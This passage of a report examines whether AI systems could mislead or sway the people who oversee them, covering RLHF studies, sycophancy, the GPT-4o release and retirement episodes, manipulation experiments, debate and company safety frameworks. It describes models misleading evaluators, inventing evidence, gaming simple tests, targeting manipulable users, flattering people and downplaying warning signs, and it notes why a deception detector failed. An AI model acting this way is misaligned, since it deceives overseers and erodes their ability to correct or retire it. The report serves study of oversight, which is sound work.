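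Finally, the person who would prefer a human is often not the person paying. The Chinese lender, not its borrowers, chose who phoned them. A company can put AI on its helpline as long as it saves more than it loses from customers leaving, even if most callers would rather speak to a person. Patients may want a human therapist, but their insurer may cover only a cheaper AI program. In jobs like these, the buyer wants a debt repaid, a complaint closed or a symptom reduced. A preference for human service protects the worker only if the people who hold it can take their money elsewhere.

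## Could AI sway the people who oversee it?

Companies rely on overseers, meaning anyone whose judgement decides how an AI system is trained or corrected, or whether it is approved or shut down. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful aims could use its persuasive ability on the people who audit it. Their participants were members of the public talking about policy or charity, so the warning assumes that the findings also apply to auditors.

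### Where human judgement enters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people score a model's answers and a second program learns to predict the scores. The developer then adjusts the model until its answers get high predicted scores. Later, other people read the model's test results, decide whether to release it, check the work of AI agents built on it, and choose what to change when something goes wrong.

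| Overseer's decision | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which answers to reward in training | A rater prefers a confident or agreeable answer to a correct one |
| Whether a test result is worrying | The model gives an innocent explanation for bad behaviour |
| Whether to release a model | Trial users like it because it flatters them |
| Whether an agent did its work properly | A fluent report discourages the supervisor from checking |
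| Whether to correct or retire a model | Users or staff have become attached to it |

Suppose an AI agent spends six hours changing a company's software, then writes a summary for a supervisor who has ten minutes to read it. The supervisor could check the summary against the record of what the agent did, but a clear and confident summary makes that seem less necessary. A tester who sees a model delete the wrong file may ask it why. By plausibly blaming an ambiguous instruction, the model could persuade the tester to treat a warning sign as a minor fault.

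These biases can arise in a system that has no aims of its own. If raters reward agreeable answers, training produces a more agreeable model. Such accidental bias should appear throughout the model's answers, so a developer can measure it by carefully checking a sample. A system pursuing its own aim would be harder to deal with, because it could be honest for months and mislead its overseers only about the decision that mattered to that aim.

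### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, demonstrated the accidental kind of bias. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Another model wrote computer programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

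Training the AI raised evaluators' approval rate for its answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, and evaluators became worse at judging them.

| Task and source of feedback in training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
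| Passages, votes from a public chatbot-comparison site | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 pp |

After training, the evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options, even though they could consult the passage.

The programming result shows how this can happen without intent. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code became less readable. The question-answering models learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly.

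Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, it had been almost perfect at catching a model that developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

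The models were tiny by today's standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the cause may well persist. Developers can reward a model for a proof that a computer has checked, but much of what people ask for, such as advice or a summary of a long report, has no definitive answer to check against. Training for those tasks still depends on what looks good to a person or to a program that imitates human judgment.

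Later research suggests that a model could also learn whom to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An overseer who sampled conversations at random could easily miss this. But simulated users may be easier to tell apart than real ones.

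### Flattery and the decision to release

An AI can win a rater's approval more easily by agreeing with them than by constructing a false argument. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and so did the programs that developers train to predict ratings. Training an AI to earn high ratings can therefore make it sycophantic even if no developer wants that.

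People may also trust a flattering model more. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants talked with an AI about personal conflicts. Those who talked with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If overseers react the same way, they could become more satisfied with a model as its advice gets worse.

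OpenAI has described a case in which flattery contributed to a release decision. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its formal test results looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

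This is stronger evidence that flattery can influence oversight than a laboratory study would be, because the overseers were professionals making a real decision. The testers' expertise helped them notice a problem that the ratings had hidden, but the company gave their impressions too little weight. The fault became obvious quickly once millions of people were using the model, though a subtler one might not have.

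### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o's users influenced a decision about retiring it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 public posts from #keep4o, the campaign to keep the model.

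OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o partly because it caused less unhealthy emotional reliance. Users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return were therefore asking for a model that the company considered worse on a measure of safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign as grief over a lost attachment, and cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

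Some users described a bond with the model. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning after losing it. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in only 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Other users had built their working methods around how GPT-4o behaved and found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. Wu also found that users objected to the quality of the replacement and to how OpenAI had decided to make the change. Customers can reasonably object when a company withdraws a tool without a good substitute.

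OpenAI (2026) gave both kinds of reason for restoring the model. Some paying subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company also wrote that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Attachment to one model seems to have affected the design of its successors, and that may matter more than the six-month delay. The influence isn't necessarily harmful, since a warmer model can be just as honest.

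OpenAI reported that, by January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's following, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Users' attachment delayed the decision to retire the model and changed what followed, but OpenAI still went ahead with the retirement.

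There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign. Its users were not overseers in the usual sense, though they had influence because they paid for the service. The people who formally decide whether to retire a model may feel differently about it. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

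In both GPT-4o episodes, people responded to the model's pleasant manner. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model has a hidden goal. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation much as Simon does, but its definition covers exploiting people's biases as well as deceiving them.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one side. In one version, they also instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group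 read cards that also favoured one side.

AI was most effective on investments. More people changed their allocation with AI than with the cards, and more staked a bonus on their final choice. On public policy, AI changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but did not reliably increase donations. Results were weakest for supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening an existing preference.

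In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the model was about equally persuasive either way on policy, and on most measures for investments. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, so some tactics may have backfired. They were more likely to change their minds when it disparaged a group or encouraged doubts about their surroundings, though these are all only correlations.

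Overseers who monitor a model for manipulative language would therefore miss much of its influence. A reviewer could find no threats or false deadlines in a transcript and conclude that the model had done nothing to sway anyone, even though it might have persuaded people by choosing which facts to mention. However, the participants were not reviewers, and the funds and supplements were fictional.

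### From survey participants to overseers

Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between India and the other two countries, and results for one subject did not predict results for another. If findings about people's views on policy don't carry over to their choice of supplements, they may not carry over to a safety engineer's decision about a release. The engineer knows more about AI than a survey volunteer does and is expected to be suspicious as part of the job.

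Expertise is probably only a partial defence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's persuasive lead was only slightly smaller among better-informed people. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and money at stake, but the trained models still fooled them. Knowing that an argument comes from a machine may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

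Time should help more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little opportunity to think of objections. A reviewer with a week and a complete record of a model's actions can stop, look things up and return to a claim that seemed odd. But an overseer may have a week to review a release and only a minute for each of the thousand test results behind it. The overseer may then ask an AI system for a summary, which again lets an AI choose which facts the overseer sees.

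False claims are a particular problem because people in the persuasion experiments barely noticed them. Bad deals also went unnoticed in Anthropic's trial market, which suggests that an overseer's satisfaction is weak evidence of good work.

Adding reviewers is an obvious safeguard, and OpenAI has begun to use outside ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. How much this helps against persuasion depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes. If each one accepts a wrong answer with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* of them accept it is

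qⁿ

At Wen and colleagues' highest rate for the first kind of feedback, about 65%, three reviewers who erred independently would all accept a wrong answer 0.65³, or 27%, of the time. Suppose instead that 40% of wrong answers fool everybody, and each reviewer independently accepts 42% of the rest. One reviewer would still accept about 65%, but all three would accept 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.42³, or 44%, and adding more reviewers could never bring that below 40%. Reviewers who use different evidence and methods therefore help more than additional people reading the same summary.

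The same applies to AI assistance. A second model can check claims much faster than a person, but if both models learned from similar data and raters, they may accept the same wrong answers.

Fading is less reassuring than it seems. Most of AI's effect on attitudes disappeared within months, but an overseer's decision can outlast the overseer's opinion. A manager who approves a release on Tuesday and has doubts on Friday has already released the model. Overseers may also talk with a system every day, while most of the evidence on fading comes from people who had a few conversations and then none. If each conversation moves opinion by *e* and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the effect immediately after a conversation eventually approaches

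e / (1 − r)

Suppose each monthly conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025. Eventually, opinion would be about 17 points above its starting level after each conversation and about 7 points above it just before the next. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, which may be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became less willing to follow Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. An overseer who talks to an AI repeatedly has more chances to discover its errors, provided somebody checks its claims.

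AI could probably bias some overseers, especially those who work quickly, alone and from the system's own account. It is much less clear that it could reverse a careful decision by several people with independent evidence. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving professional reviewers the file on a model with a known flaw, letting a random half question the model about it, and comparing how many in each half approve the release.

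### Two advocates and a judge

Persuasive ability can also help overseers when two AI systems debate each other. Each system defends a different answer, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can reach the truth without knowing the subject.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which human debaters could read a long story, while judges could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people. When they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were right 74% of the time. A comparison with weaker AI debaters suggested that greater skill at arguing makes debates more accurate but single advisers more misleading.

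Khan and colleagues then used language models as the advocates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, judges became better at identifying the truth. Wen and colleagues found the reverse. An important difference is that their evaluators heard from only one advocate, and nobody pointed out its mistakes.

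These debates had favourable conditions. One of the two answers was right, the evidence was in a text, and judges could see which quotations were genuine. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate consistently beat a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. But when the judge already had all the information the debaters had, debate gave mixed results compared with the judge answering alone.

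Debate would suit some oversight decisions better than others. One model could argue that an agent had finished its work and another that it hadn't, both using the agent's records as evidence. They would probably have less evidence to cite in a dispute over whether a model will behave well in an untested situation. Both models might also miss the decisive point because they share a blind spot, or avoid raising it because they share an aim.

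### How companies and governments treat the risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

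The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile person uses the model to cause harm. It separately covers the danger that a model might escape human control, with a warning level based on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Talking a reviewer into a bad decision could count as getting around oversight, but the level's definition does not mention persuasion.

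The division between manipulation and loss of control affects when safeguards apply. Google requires safeguards against manipulation before it releases a model outside the company. Safeguards against loss of control can also apply to risky uses inside the company, where many overseers first work with a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, keeps the same division and includes outside testing for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses the two risks separately.

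OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reduced the list of tracked categories to three. The original framework had included persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would stop assessing models for this risk before release. It planned to rely instead on its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

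Those restrictions limit what customers may do with a model, but they would not detect a model that had become good at winning its evaluators' approval. OpenAI did name "undermining safeguards", which might include that behaviour, as a subject for further research. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity, a reason unrelated to persuasion.

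The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries to inform governments, also discusses manipulation mainly as something malicious people do with AI. It found that such use was documented but not yet widespread. It separately covers people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily, which it treats as a risk to human autonomy. An overseer who accepts a misleading summary without checking it could be an example of either problem. The report came out in February 2026, before Hackenburg and colleagues had finished their contests with expert persuaders.

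Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour itself, because it is easier to observe before release than its eventual consequences. Measuring behaviour is also useful for oversight, because people responsible for recognising harm may be slow to report it if the model has misled them.
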